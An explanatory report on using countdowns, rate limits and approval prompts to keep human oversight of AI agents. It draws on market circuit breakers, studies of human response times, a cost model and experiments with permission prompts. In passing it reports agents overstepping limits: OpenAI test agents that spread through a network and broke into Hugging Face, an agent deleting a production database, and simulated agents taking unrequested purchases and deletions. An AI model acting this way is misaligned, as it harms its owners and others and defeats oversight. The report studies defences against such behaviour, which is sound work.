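| Trigger | Length of pause |
|---|---|
| One stock stays at the edge of its price band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| S&P 500 falls 7% | 15 minutes, but no pause from 3:25 p.m. |
| S&P 500 falls 13% | 15 minutes, but no pause from 3:25 p.m. |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |

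A stock's main exchange can extend its pause by another five minutes if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, according to FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*. Firms trading the stock privately and all other exchanges must also observe the pause, so traders can no longer avoid it by trading elsewhere.

These five-minute pauses are long enough for a trader to read the news, call a colleague and change an order. The 15-second wait beforehand lets a brief price error correct itself without triggering a pause.

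The market-wide pause did not take effect in 2010 because, at that time of day, it required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, which had dropped just under 10%. Today's lower threshold makes a pause more likely, including when prices are falling for good reason. By 23 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the 7% threshold had stopped trading four times that year, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020). Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT Sloan, questioned whether so many pauses were necessary during a real economic shock.

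### The rush before a halt

A trading pause can encourage the selling it is supposed to calm, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose an investor needs to sell shares today, the market is down 6%, and a 7% fall will close it until tomorrow. Selling now means accepting a poor price, but an investor who waits may be unable to sell today. If enough investors reason this way, their sales deepen the fall to 7% and close the market.

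In January 2016, China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes if the main share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On the first trading day under the rules, the index fell 5%, triggering the pause. When trading resumed, the index reached the 7% limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). A brokerage's head of sales trading said that investors had rushed to sell because they feared further falls. Three days later, the market closed about half an hour after opening, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker Boon or Bane* (2016). Regulators suspended the rules after four trading days.

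*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a rule that halts trading when prices reach a threshold. With the rule, prices became more volatile and trading increased sharply as the threshold approached, which made a halt more likely. Market data supported these predictions. In the model, the overall effect of halts on investors can be positive or negative.

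The Chinese evidence is disputed. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, a study of intraday trading, found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. A market that has just fallen 5% on bad news may fall another 2% anyway, and four days of trading provide few cases for distinguishing this from a magnet effect. China's thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two thresholds in the United States.

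Agents could cause a similar rush. If several agents share a token bucket and can see that it is nearly empty, each has a reason to use the remaining tokens before the others do. An agent that expects a pause at 5 p.m. might hurry through its deletions at 4:55. Reserving some tokens for each agent would help with the first problem, and enforcing the usual rate limit until the pause would help with the second.

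### Applying these rules to agents

An agent's owner can copy how exchanges enforce delays. The service that holds the data or money should delay every request, whether it comes from a person, an agent or the service's own software.

The trigger should also be set in advance. CME's software stopped trading within milliseconds because nobody had to decide whether the fall was serious enough. Knight Capital had no such rule for disconnecting its router. An email provider could automatically pause deletions after, say, 200 in a minute, then tell the owner the reason and when deletions will resume. An owner who knows the pause will last 15 minutes can decide whether to investigate now or finish a phone call first.

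A sudden fall in price on an exchange alerts every trader at once, and anyone who thinks the price is too low can make money by buying. Most agent systems lack this advantage. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, usually nothing alerts outsiders and no stranger would profit from fixing it. The owner may be the only person who could recognise the mistake.

In some cases, a count of deletions or payments can trigger a pause for an agent, as price does on an exchange, but a count would miss an agent that sent a single confidential file to the wrong client. A five-minute delay on every email would not help either if the owner saw nothing wrong with the message, because the client would still receive the file.

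## How long a delay must be for a person to respond

A delay has to be longer than the time somebody who can stop the action takes to respond. Published response times range from about a second, for drivers taking over from an automated car, to two weeks, for companies with an intruder in their network. An agent's owner's response time could fall almost anywhere in that range, depending mostly on whether she is watching.

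### The parts of response time

Suppose an agent announces that it will delete a customer database. Six things have to happen before a person can stop it:

1. The alert arrives. A text message takes seconds, but some alerting software waits a little to see whether it can combine several alerts into one.
2. Somebody notices it. An engineer at incident.io, which sells software for handling outages, describes a personal set-up in *Customers over control*: a push notification and a text straight away, then a phone call after two minutes.
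3. That person opens it, which may mean finding a laptop and logging in.
4. They work out what the action would do.
5. They decide whether to stop it.
6. The stop takes effect.

Any of these steps can take up most of the time. For Yue, it was the last one.

Sometimes a person responds to an alert but makes the wrong decision. On 27 June 2026 an alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to agents that were using an improvised message board to move around a network during a test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The staff decided the test could continue, and OpenAI's agents later broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A longer delay would probably not have helped, because the staff had already looked and made up their minds.

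### Drivers and nurses

Some self-driving cars ask the driver to take over in situations the car can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 papers on how long drivers take to respond, measured from the car's request to their first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds.

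Response times vary widely even among drivers taking over from an automated car. In most respects their task is easier than that of an agent's owner, because they are already in the seat and can usually see the danger by looking up. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, non-emergency takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites the study as a reason to report the full spread of times. A delay based on the average would be too short for slower responders.

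Giving people much more time than they need can also make them respond worse. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers go better when the driver has some time to spare, but worse when the warning comes far too early. One reason is that a driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm. An owner who gets two hours' notice of a deletion might likewise put off reading it and then forget.

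Nurses in intensive care are also on duty and expecting alarms, but they may be in another room. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten newborn babies in a Dutch hospital for about 2,400 hours. The monitors sent every critical alarm to a device the nurses carried. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms, and the median time for those responses was 55 seconds.

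The nurses may still have noticed the other 74% of alarms. In a survey, they said they look at the device at once, then decide whether to go based on what they know about the baby. Many alarms also ended before anyone could have reached the room. The most common type, for low blood oxygen, lasted a median of ten seconds. The result still matters for countdowns, because waiting longer might not have brought a nurse to many of the remaining alarms.

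### Engineers on call

Companies that run online services have engineers take turns being on call, and software can page them at any hour if something breaks. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for the most urgent services and 30 minutes for others. The shorter time follows from what the company promises its users. A service that must work 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months, so waiting half an hour for an engineer to reach a computer during an outage would exceed that limit.

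Some teams have less time. A guest on Google's *SRE Prodcast* recalled working on a network team whose members had to be at a computer fixing the problem within three minutes of a page. GitLab, which hosts software projects, expects its second line of engineers to respond in under 15 minutes, according to its *Measuring Success*.

These times are targets, and meeting them restricts what people can do while on call. Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018) points out that someone with a five-minute target can go as far as the laundry room, whereas someone with 30 minutes can go out to dinner with a laptop. The owner of a personal agent is not on call and has no colleague to cover for her, so a five-minute countdown is more demanding than it seems.

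Measured times are similar to the targets. In PagerDuty's *The State of Digital Operations* (2021), which draws on records from the company's paging software, larger customers' average time to acknowledge an alert fell from six minutes to under four as they gained experience. Acknowledging an alert can mean just tapping a button. The report also counts an incident as critical only if somebody acknowledged it within four hours, so the averages leave out the slowest cases if they use the same definition.

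incident.io analysed more than 100,000 incidents for *What does good incident management look like?* and timed a later step, the first message a person wrote in the team's chat. This typically came four to five minutes after the alert, and took nearly twice as long at night. The company advises its customers to establish whether the problem is real within 15 to 20 minutes of the alert, a period that includes those first four or five minutes.

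Both companies' customers have rotas and paging software. An owner whose only alert is an email would probably be slower.

### Security teams

Understanding an alert can take longer than getting to it. In a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on a tool for investigating cyberattacks, security analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert. An agent's deletion is often easier to judge than a suspected attack, especially if the notice explains what the deletion will affect. But a ten-minute delay is too short for an engineer who needs five minutes to reach a computer and another 15 to understand the problem.

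Without an alert, response times are far longer. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), by the security company Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. It reports that intruders had been in a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them. In 48% of cases, the organisation first learned of the intrusion from outsiders, sometimes the attackers themselves. Intruders try to hide and most malfunctioning agents don't, so an ordinary mistake would probably be detected sooner. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal alert about the break-in came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

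### Nights and weekends

Response times therefore fall into two clusters. People who are watching or on call usually respond within seconds or minutes. Otherwise, the response comes hours or days later, when someone returns to work or a customer complains.

A delay that ends between clusters of response times achieves little more than a short one. If an agent announces a deletion at 11 p.m. and its owner is asleep until 7 a.m., she will miss both a ten-minute countdown and a six-hour one. A nine-hour countdown would give her an hour to respond.

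Companies create part of this gap on purpose. incident.io lets its customers hold less important overnight alerts until working hours. *DeepTriage* (2020), a paper on how a cloud provider assigns incidents to engineers, gives a typical target of two to three days for the least serious incidents.

For an agent that works around the clock, the useful length depends on the working week. Suppose its mistakes are equally likely at any hour, and its owner looks at its work only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday. If she spots every mistake as soon as she is back, these are the shares she could stop:

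| Length of delay | Mistakes she could stop |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| 1 hour | 27% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 16 hours | 71% |
| 48 hours | 90% |
| 64 hours | 100% |

The "none" row shows mistakes that happen while she is at work, assuming she reacts instantly. Sixteen hours covers a weeknight, and 64 hours covers a weekend. With a 48-hour window, such as Railway's, she would not catch in time anything the agent deleted between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Saturday, unless an email or a complaint reached her over the weekend.

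The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, according to Upsun, a rival hosting company. Railway's chief executive stepped in on Sunday evening. Crane had reported the loss within minutes, so the delay was Railway's. When only the provider can restore the data, the window has to be long enough for the provider to respond after a weekend.

Public holidays make the gap longer. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident reports* describe a data catalogue that was probably down for the whole Easter weekend in 2025. Staff restored it about two and a half hours after they learned of the outage. The gap between 5 p.m. on the Thursday before Easter and 9 a.m. the following Tuesday is 112 hours, more than twice Railway's window. The seven-day minimum for AWS encryption keys would cover that gap, and a 30-day window would cover most people's vacations.

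### Calculating the best length

A longer delay catches more mistakes but costs more, so the best length depends on the balance between the two. Let *D* be the length of the delay and *c* the cost of each minute of waiting, whatever that cost consists of. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *L* the loss if it goes through. *F*(*D*) is the share of alerts that get a response within *D* minutes, and *q* is the chance that the person who responds recognises a harmful action as harmful. The expected cost of each action is:

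*cD* + *pL*(1 − *qF*(*D*))

The first term is the loss from waiting, which applies to every action. The second is the average loss from harmful actions that nobody stops.

A common assumption is that response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *t* minutes. *F*(*D*) is then 1 − *e*^(−*D*/*t*). One more minute of delay costs *c*. It also saves about (*pqL*/*t*) × *e*^(−*D*/*t*), which shrinks as the delay grows, because fewer people are left who have yet to respond. The best delay is the one at which the two are equal:

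*D*\* = *t* ln(*pqL*/(*ct*))

This holds if *pqL* is greater than *ct*. Otherwise even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best delay is zero.

Suppose the mean response time is 10 minutes, one action in a thousand is harmful, reviewers recognise half of the harmful ones, and waiting costs 50 cents a minute. If a harmful action costs $100,000, then *pqL* is $50 and *ct* is $5, so the best delay is 10 × ln(10), or about 23 minutes.

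| Delay | Cost of waiting | Average loss | Total per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 10 minutes | $5.00 | $68.39 | $73.39 |
| 23 minutes | $11.50 | $55.01 | $66.51 |
| 1 hour | $30.00 | $50.12 | $80.12 |
| 2 hours | $60.00 | $50.00 | $110.00 |

A two-hour delay is worse than no delay. A delay of any length leaves the average loss at $50 or more, because reviewers fail to recognise half of the harmful actions however much time they have.

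If a harmful action would cost only $100, *pqL* is five cents, and no delay is worthwhile. With the other numbers unchanged, a delay becomes worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeds $10,000. Beyond that point, each tenfold increase in the loss adds 23 minutes to the best delay, so a rough estimate of the loss is enough. In this example, a delay ten minutes longer or shorter than the best one costs less than $4 extra per action.

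The best delay gets longer as reviewers get slower, but only up to a point. If the mean response time rises from 10 minutes to 30, the best delay rises from 23 minutes to 36. But if it reaches 100 minutes, the best delay drops to zero, because the loss from waiting exceeds the value of the answer. It would then be better to find a faster reviewer or a way to reduce the loss from waiting.

### When response times are not exponential

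Under an exponential distribution, the chance that somebody responds to an unanswered alert in the next minute is the same whether the alert is one second or eight hours old. Real response times differ from this pattern in several ways.

Nobody responds in the first few moments. If an engineer needs at least three minutes to reach a computer, a two-minute countdown delays the agent without giving the engineer time to respond. If everyone has the same minimum, the formula still applies to the time after it, and the best delay in the example rises from 23 minutes to 26.

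Some responses take far longer than an exponential distribution predicts. The mean of an exponential distribution is always about 1.44 times its median, but in incident.io's data on the gaps between status updates during serious incidents, a typical customer had a median gap of 30 minutes and a mean of 310 minutes. PagerDuty found a similar pattern in the time customers took to resolve incidents. Most medians were 20 minutes or less, and a few very long incidents pulled up the means.

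Status updates aren't responses to alerts, but they show how much a misleading mean could distort the recommended delay. If response times had a mean of 310 minutes, the formula would give a best delay of zero in the $100,000 example. An exponential distribution with a median of 30 minutes has a mean of about 43 minutes, which gives a best delay of 36 minutes. The 36-minute delay is more sensible, since half of the responses arrive within 30 minutes.

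Response times also jump when a page has to go to a second person. The system that *DeepTriage* describes, for example, calls a second engineer if the first doesn't answer. A countdown that ends just before that call gives the second engineer no chance to respond. incident.io suggests that the first person should miss fewer than 20% of pages, so even a well-run team will need the second call fairly often.

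Response times increase most between people who are at work and people who have gone home. Suppose people answer 60% of alerts within 30 minutes and the rest the next morning, up to 16 hours after the alert. With the same costs as before, a 30-minute delay costs $15 per action and prevents an average of $30 in losses. Extending it to 16 hours costs another $465 and prevents only $20 more. The longer delay pays only if the extra waiting costs less than about two cents a minute.

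Deletions can meet that condition more easily than most actions. If the owner meant to delete the data, she loses little beyond the storage charge when the provider keeps it for another week. A client waiting for an email would lose much more from the same delay. That helps explain why recovery windows last for days while undo windows for email last for seconds.

Finally, some alerts never get a response, as with many of the nurses' alarms. If people respond to only 60% of alerts, and their response times follow the same exponential pattern, the best delay falls from 23 minutes to about 18.

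An operator with a log of past response times does not need to assume that they follow an exponential distribution. The operator can calculate from the log what share of responses arrived within each possible delay, put those shares into the cost formula, and choose the delay with the lowest cost. A new agent has no such log, so its operator might start by sending a few harmless test alerts, including some at night.

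### More time but no more reviewers

The formula treats each action as the only one waiting, but a reviewer may have many. If each action takes two minutes to check, an agent that submits 20 an hour creates 40 minutes of work for the reviewer every hour. At 40 an hour, it creates 80 minutes of work, and no delay is long enough for her to clear the queue.

Suppose she checks the actions in order. The queue grows by 20 minutes of work every hour, so after three hours a new action has to wait an hour. If the countdown lasts an hour, about ten of every 40 actions then run unchecked. A two-hour countdown postpones this until the sixth hour. An approval gate would block those ten instead, and the number of blocked actions would keep growing.

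A longer delay does help with bursts. If an agent submits 30 actions at once and then nothing for an hour, the reviewer can check them all with a one-hour countdown, but only five with a ten-minute one. Actions that arrive at random also bunch together by chance. At 20 an hour, an action waits about two minutes on average before the reviewer starts on it, according to queueing theory. At 29 an hour, just under her limit of 30, the average wait is 29 minutes.

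Security teams already have more alerts than they can check. *SherAgent* describes an operations centre that gets hundreds of serious alerts a day after software has filtered out most of the others. At 10 to 20 minutes each, an analyst who did nothing else could check 24 to 48 in eight hours. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that teams often receive thousands of alerts a day, with one to five minutes for each.

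Google says an engineer should have at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because each takes an average of six hours, including the repair and a written account of what went wrong. Checking an agent's deletion takes much less time, but the limit can be calculated the same way, by dividing the length of the shift by the time each check takes.

Most published figures can't show how many alerts one person can handle, because they measure how long an alert was open, which may include hours when nobody was working on it. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs of AI in security work, finds this problem in industry estimates and relies on the judgement of experienced staff instead. It assumes ten minutes of work for a minor alert: two to sort it, five to analyse it and three to write it up. At that rate, one person could handle six an hour.

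When reviewing takes more time than is available, the operator can add reviewers, hold fewer actions for review or slow the agent down. If a reviewer needs two minutes per action, a token bucket that refills at 25 an hour would keep the work just within her capacity. If the operator does none of these, she can review 40 actions an hour by spending 90 seconds on each, but she will probably recognise fewer harmful ones.

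## Whether people notice the danger in the time they are given

Even when a delay gives a person enough time to respond, she may look at a harmful action and let it through. The $100,000 example assumed that people who respond recognise half of the harmful actions (*q* in the formula), but experiments suggest the share can be much lower.

### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that, for most subscribers, Claude Code would by default let an automated check decide whether to allow each action instead of asking the user. To support the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a paid coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and approved or refused permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text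 of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

With this many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. The result is less certain to apply to people doing their own work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer who approves a destructive command in a test environment might hesitate on her own laptop. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual.

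Anthropic was also comparing manual approval with the product it wanted people to use instead. It does not quote the dangerous commands, report how long the testers looked at them, or say whether the swap came at a random point in the session. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, and fatigue would explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) found it easy to believe that people stop reading such prompts, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions.

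The study tested approval gates, not countdowns. A tester who approved a dangerous command out of habit would probably have let a countdown run out too. But people who rarely have to click may not form the same habit, or they may pay even less attention to a notice they never have to answer.

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of plans, in which Claude describes what it intends to do before it starts. This suggests that many users read the plans, but some may reject a plan because they want the job done differently, not because they noticed a danger.

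If *q* is 13.6% instead of 50%, the best delay in the $100,000 example falls from 23 minutes to 10, and the saving per action falls from about $33 to less than $4. If *q* is 5%, no delay is worth its cost.

### Prompts in plain language

People did better in a smaller experiment with plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Each prompt described the action in everyday words, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

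One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision, so they could tell many of the actions apart quickly.

The 59.6% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Some of the approvals in Yan's study may also not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but some people might welcome it.

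Results from Yan's other two groups suggest that fewer prompts alone may not help people decide better. In one group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. These participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

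In the other group, participants first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then answered about 11 prompts each, yet approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to this group.

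### Making people wait before they can click

If people click without reading, an obvious remedy is to disable the button for a few seconds. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested this in *Your Attention Please* (2013) by asking people to review three online games, without telling them it was a security study. On the third game's website, which the researchers secretly ran, participants read that the site needed a Microsoft plug-in and saw what looked like a Windows installation prompt. The prompt listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others.

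Of the people who began the study, 2,277 reached the prompt. The researchers randomly gave them different versions of it. In some, a yellow highlight moved across the prompt to the publisher's name, either with or without a five-second wait before the install button worked. Other versions required participants to swipe the mouse across the name or retype it. These are the shares of people who installed the software in six of the twelve versions:

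| Version of the prompt | Fake publisher | Real publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 63% |
| Publisher's name in yellow on black | 39% | 65% |
| Moving highlight, no wait | 43% | 70% |
| Moving highlight, five-second wait | 31% | 60% |
| Swipe across the name | 36% | 56% |
| Retype the name | 32% | 60% |

With the ordinary prompt, people installed software from the fake publisher almost as often as from the real one. The highlight with a five-second wait roughly halved installations from the fake publisher and had little effect on installations from the real one. Changing the colours of the publisher's name achieved much of this without a wait. Only the version that required retyping did significantly better than the colour change, and only on one measure. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from directing people to the right words.

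A second experiment with 573 people tested whether a longer wait works better. A game asked for permission either to store a website cookie, which is harmless, or to access every file on the computer. Extending the wait from five seconds to ten cut approvals of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, but it also cut approvals of the harmless one from 36% to 24%. The longer wait seems to have made people give up more often without helping them tell the requests apart. Each of these groups had fewer than 40 people, so the evidence is weak.

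Retyping the name made people look at it but did not always stop them from installing the software. Thirty-one of the 96 people who had to type the fake publisher's name installed it anyway, and 23 of them later picked the fake name correctly from a list. In pilot tests, people who noticed the misspelling and still installed the software often said their antivirus program would protect them. An agent's owner could make the same mistake by assuming there is a backup when she reads that a database is about to be deleted.

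### What happens after many prompts

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by asking 872 people to dismiss the same prompt as many times as they could in five minutes. At first only the "yes" button worked, and a line of text counted the prompts they had dismissed. Halfway through, the line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early.

Only 14% of people with the ordinary prompt obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared. By then, most people had stopped reading the line. Colours no longer helped, and only 15% of the people who saw them obeyed. The highlight with a wait raised the figure to 59%, and making people retype the line raised it to nearly three-quarters. So a wait can still direct attention to a line that people have learned to ignore, at least for a few minutes. The task had nothing to do with security, though, and people who found the waits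 annoying may have been looking for a way to avoid them.

This experiment had no group that saw the change after only a few prompts, so it could not measure how much attention people had lost. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added such groups. With the ordinary prompt, repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change by two-thirds. Some of the designs that made people wait also became less effective. The two that forced people to interact with the text, presumably by swiping or retyping, remained effective.

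This is a problem for countdowns, because the designs that stayed most effective when people saw them repeatedly require the person to do something before the action can go ahead. Software that makes the owner type a database's name before deleting it has an approval gate. A countdown can show a clearly worded, highlighted warning, but it cannot make the owner read it.

### Time to think before seeing the advice

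Waiting might also help by giving people time to form their own opinion. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for features that interrupt a quick judgement in this way. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation, and gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples.

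Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of holding back an AI's suggestion in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment that analyzed data from 199 participants. People looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI, set to identify that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, made suggestions. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, make their own choice first, or click a button to ask for the suggestion.

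When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it at once, and 48% of the time with the three forcing designs combined. The forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the designs made no significant difference to performance.

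The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that waiting is better than making a choice first. The effect also depended on the person. The share following the AI's mistakes fell from 77% to 57% among people who said they enjoyed thinking hard, and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Each person answered only 12 scored questions with a given design, and the experiment did not test whether the benefit would last for weeks.

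The wait in an agent's countdown also comes at a different time. In the experiment, people could study the photograph before they knew what the AI would suggest, whereas a countdown starts when the agent announces what it is about to do. To copy the experiment, the software could ask the owner which folders she still needs before it shows her the ones the agent wants to delete. A mismatch would then stand out, but answering the question is more work than reading a notice.

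### Why browsers briefly disable buttons

Some web browsers, including Firefox, disable the button on some installation or permission prompts for a short time after the prompt appears, typically a second or less. This prevents people from clicking a button they haven't had time to see. A malicious game, for example, could have a visitor click rapidly on one spot and then trigger a permission prompt whose "Allow" button appears there. Without the delay, the next click would grant the permission. The same could happen by accident if someone were double-clicking or typing when a prompt opened.

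A one-second delay is long enough to stop a click or key press that the user had already begun from answering a browser's permission prompt, but too short for the user to judge whether a program should have access to a camera. Agent software could usefully copy the delay. An owner who is typing a message when an approval prompt opens might press Enter and approve a deletion without seeing the request. A one-second lock would prevent that, but it would not help an owner who sees the prompt and approves it out of habit.

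### Fewer, larger and clearer decisions

Extra time is most likely to help someone who is already looking at the action and can understand it. If the owner has opened a list of 40 files that an agent is about to delete, two more minutes may let her find the one she needs to keep. The added time probably won't change the outcome if she sees only a command she can't interpret, or dismisses the notice out of habit.

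Giving her fewer decisions, with more at stake in each, may help more. One notice about moving 2,300 emails is easier to take seriously than 2,300 notices about single emails. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) proposes a mathematical model for choosing when the user should confirm an agent's actions during a long task. However, Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts are not enough, and even the testers in Anthropic's study who got the dangerous command early missed it about 83% of the time. A large decision can also hide a small danger, such as one contract among the 2,300 emails, so the notice should list unusual items separately.

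Clearer information can help people notice danger without making them wait. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined about 2.6 million medical orders for nearly 72,000 patients. Staff entered significantly fewer orders for the wrong person when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record, and the photographs took none of their time. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the difference. For an agent, the equivalent might be a notice showing the database's name, the word "live" and the number of customers who used it that day.

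No published experiment appears to have tested countdowns on agent actions directly. Yan's simulated day could be adapted to do so by giving some people approval prompts and others countdowns of ten seconds, a minute or ten minutes. Participants would need other work to do, since owners rarely sit watching for notices. The researchers would also have to count how many useful actions people cancelled, because a countdown that made people nervous enough to cancel everything would otherwise appear completely successful.

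## What delays cost in speed and usefulness

Every delay slows good actions as well as bad ones. The loss in speed and usefulness depends on how many actions the software holds, how long it holds them and whether the agent has anything else to do in the meantime.

### The time that holds add

Suppose a task has *n* steps of *s* seconds each, and the software holds *m* of them for *D* seconds each. If the agent does nothing during the holds, the task takes *ns* + *mD* seconds.

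In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) timed an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through 277 steps. It averaged 3.75 seconds per step, so a 200-step task would take 12.5 minutes with no holds.

| Actions held | Length of each hold | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.5 minutes |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 3 | 10 minutes | 42.5 minutes |
| All 200 | 30 seconds | 112.5 minutes |
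| All 200 | 10 minutes | 33.5 hours |

A 30-second hold on every action makes the task nine times as long, but holding only three actions adds a minute and a half, which few owners would notice.

Holding every action multiplies the length of a task by 1 + *D*/*s*, where *D* is the length of the hold and *s* is the average time per step, so it slows fast agents most. According to *TomasuLLM* (2026), a paper on speeding up agents, coding agents often spend more time on builds, tests and restarts than on generating text. If the average step takes 30 seconds, a 30-second hold on every action doubles the length of the task. But if agents become twice as fast as the one that Chen and colleagues timed, the same hold makes a task 17 times as long, and the people who have to respond won't speed up to match.

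### Working during the wait

An agent can save time by leaving the held actions until last and announcing them together. Three ten-minute countdowns then run at once, and the 200-step task takes 22.5 minutes instead of 42.5.

Holding actions until the end of a task works only if no later step depends on them. An agent moving a company's records to a new database can delete the old copies last, but an agent that needs a supplier's price to continue can't wait until the end to email the supplier.

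Let *k* be the number of held actions in the longest chain where each depends on the one before. If the agent always works on whatever is ready, the task takes at most *ns* + *kD*. For three unrelated deletions, *k* is 1, so the holds add at most one delay. If each deletion has to wait for the previous one, *k* is 3 and the holds can add the full half hour.

Announcing actions together also gives the owner more to check at once, so a large batch needs a longer countdown.

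### Running ahead in a copy

Even when steps depend on each other, an agent can sometimes continue in a private copy of its files as if the hold had already ended. If the owner cancels, the software deletes the copy. Computer processors use the same method, called speculative execution, when they start on an instruction before it is certain to be needed.

Several research systems run an agent's likely next actions early to avoid waiting for models and tools. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu and Kundu, 2026) describes a system in which a small, fast model guesses the next few actions and runs them in a copy of the environment while a larger model chooses the next action. If the larger model's choice matches the first guess, the system keeps the rest of the guessed actions too. This cut running time by 19% on a set of simulated telecom customer-service tasks and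 by 45% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, though the agent completed slightly fewer of the AppWorld tasks.

*Speculative Actions* (2025) extends the idea to waiting for a person's response. That response should be easy to guess during a countdown, because the owner will usually let the action run. If owners cancel one action in a hundred, an agent that works ahead for ten minutes wastes an average of six seconds of work per countdown.

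Some actions can't be tested on a copy, and *AOSpec* (2026) excludes any action whose effects the software can't isolate. An agent can test a deletion on copied files, for example, but it can't find out how a client will reply to an email without sending it.

### Fewer stops in Claude Code

Anthropic's switch from approval prompts to automated checks, which it calls auto mode, gives a rough idea of how much stopping for human approval slows work. Anthropic says users at business customers that adopted it shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

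Both figures come from the company that sells the product, and neither comes from a controlled experiment. The customers who adopted auto mode may already have been writing more code, or may have had more work suited to long unattended runs. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or usefulness.

The nine-fold figure measures the time between stops, not speed. Suppose an agent used to stop every four minutes and now stops every 36. If its user answers each prompt in five seconds, the change saves about a minute an hour. If the user has gone home, avoiding a stop can save a whole night of waiting.

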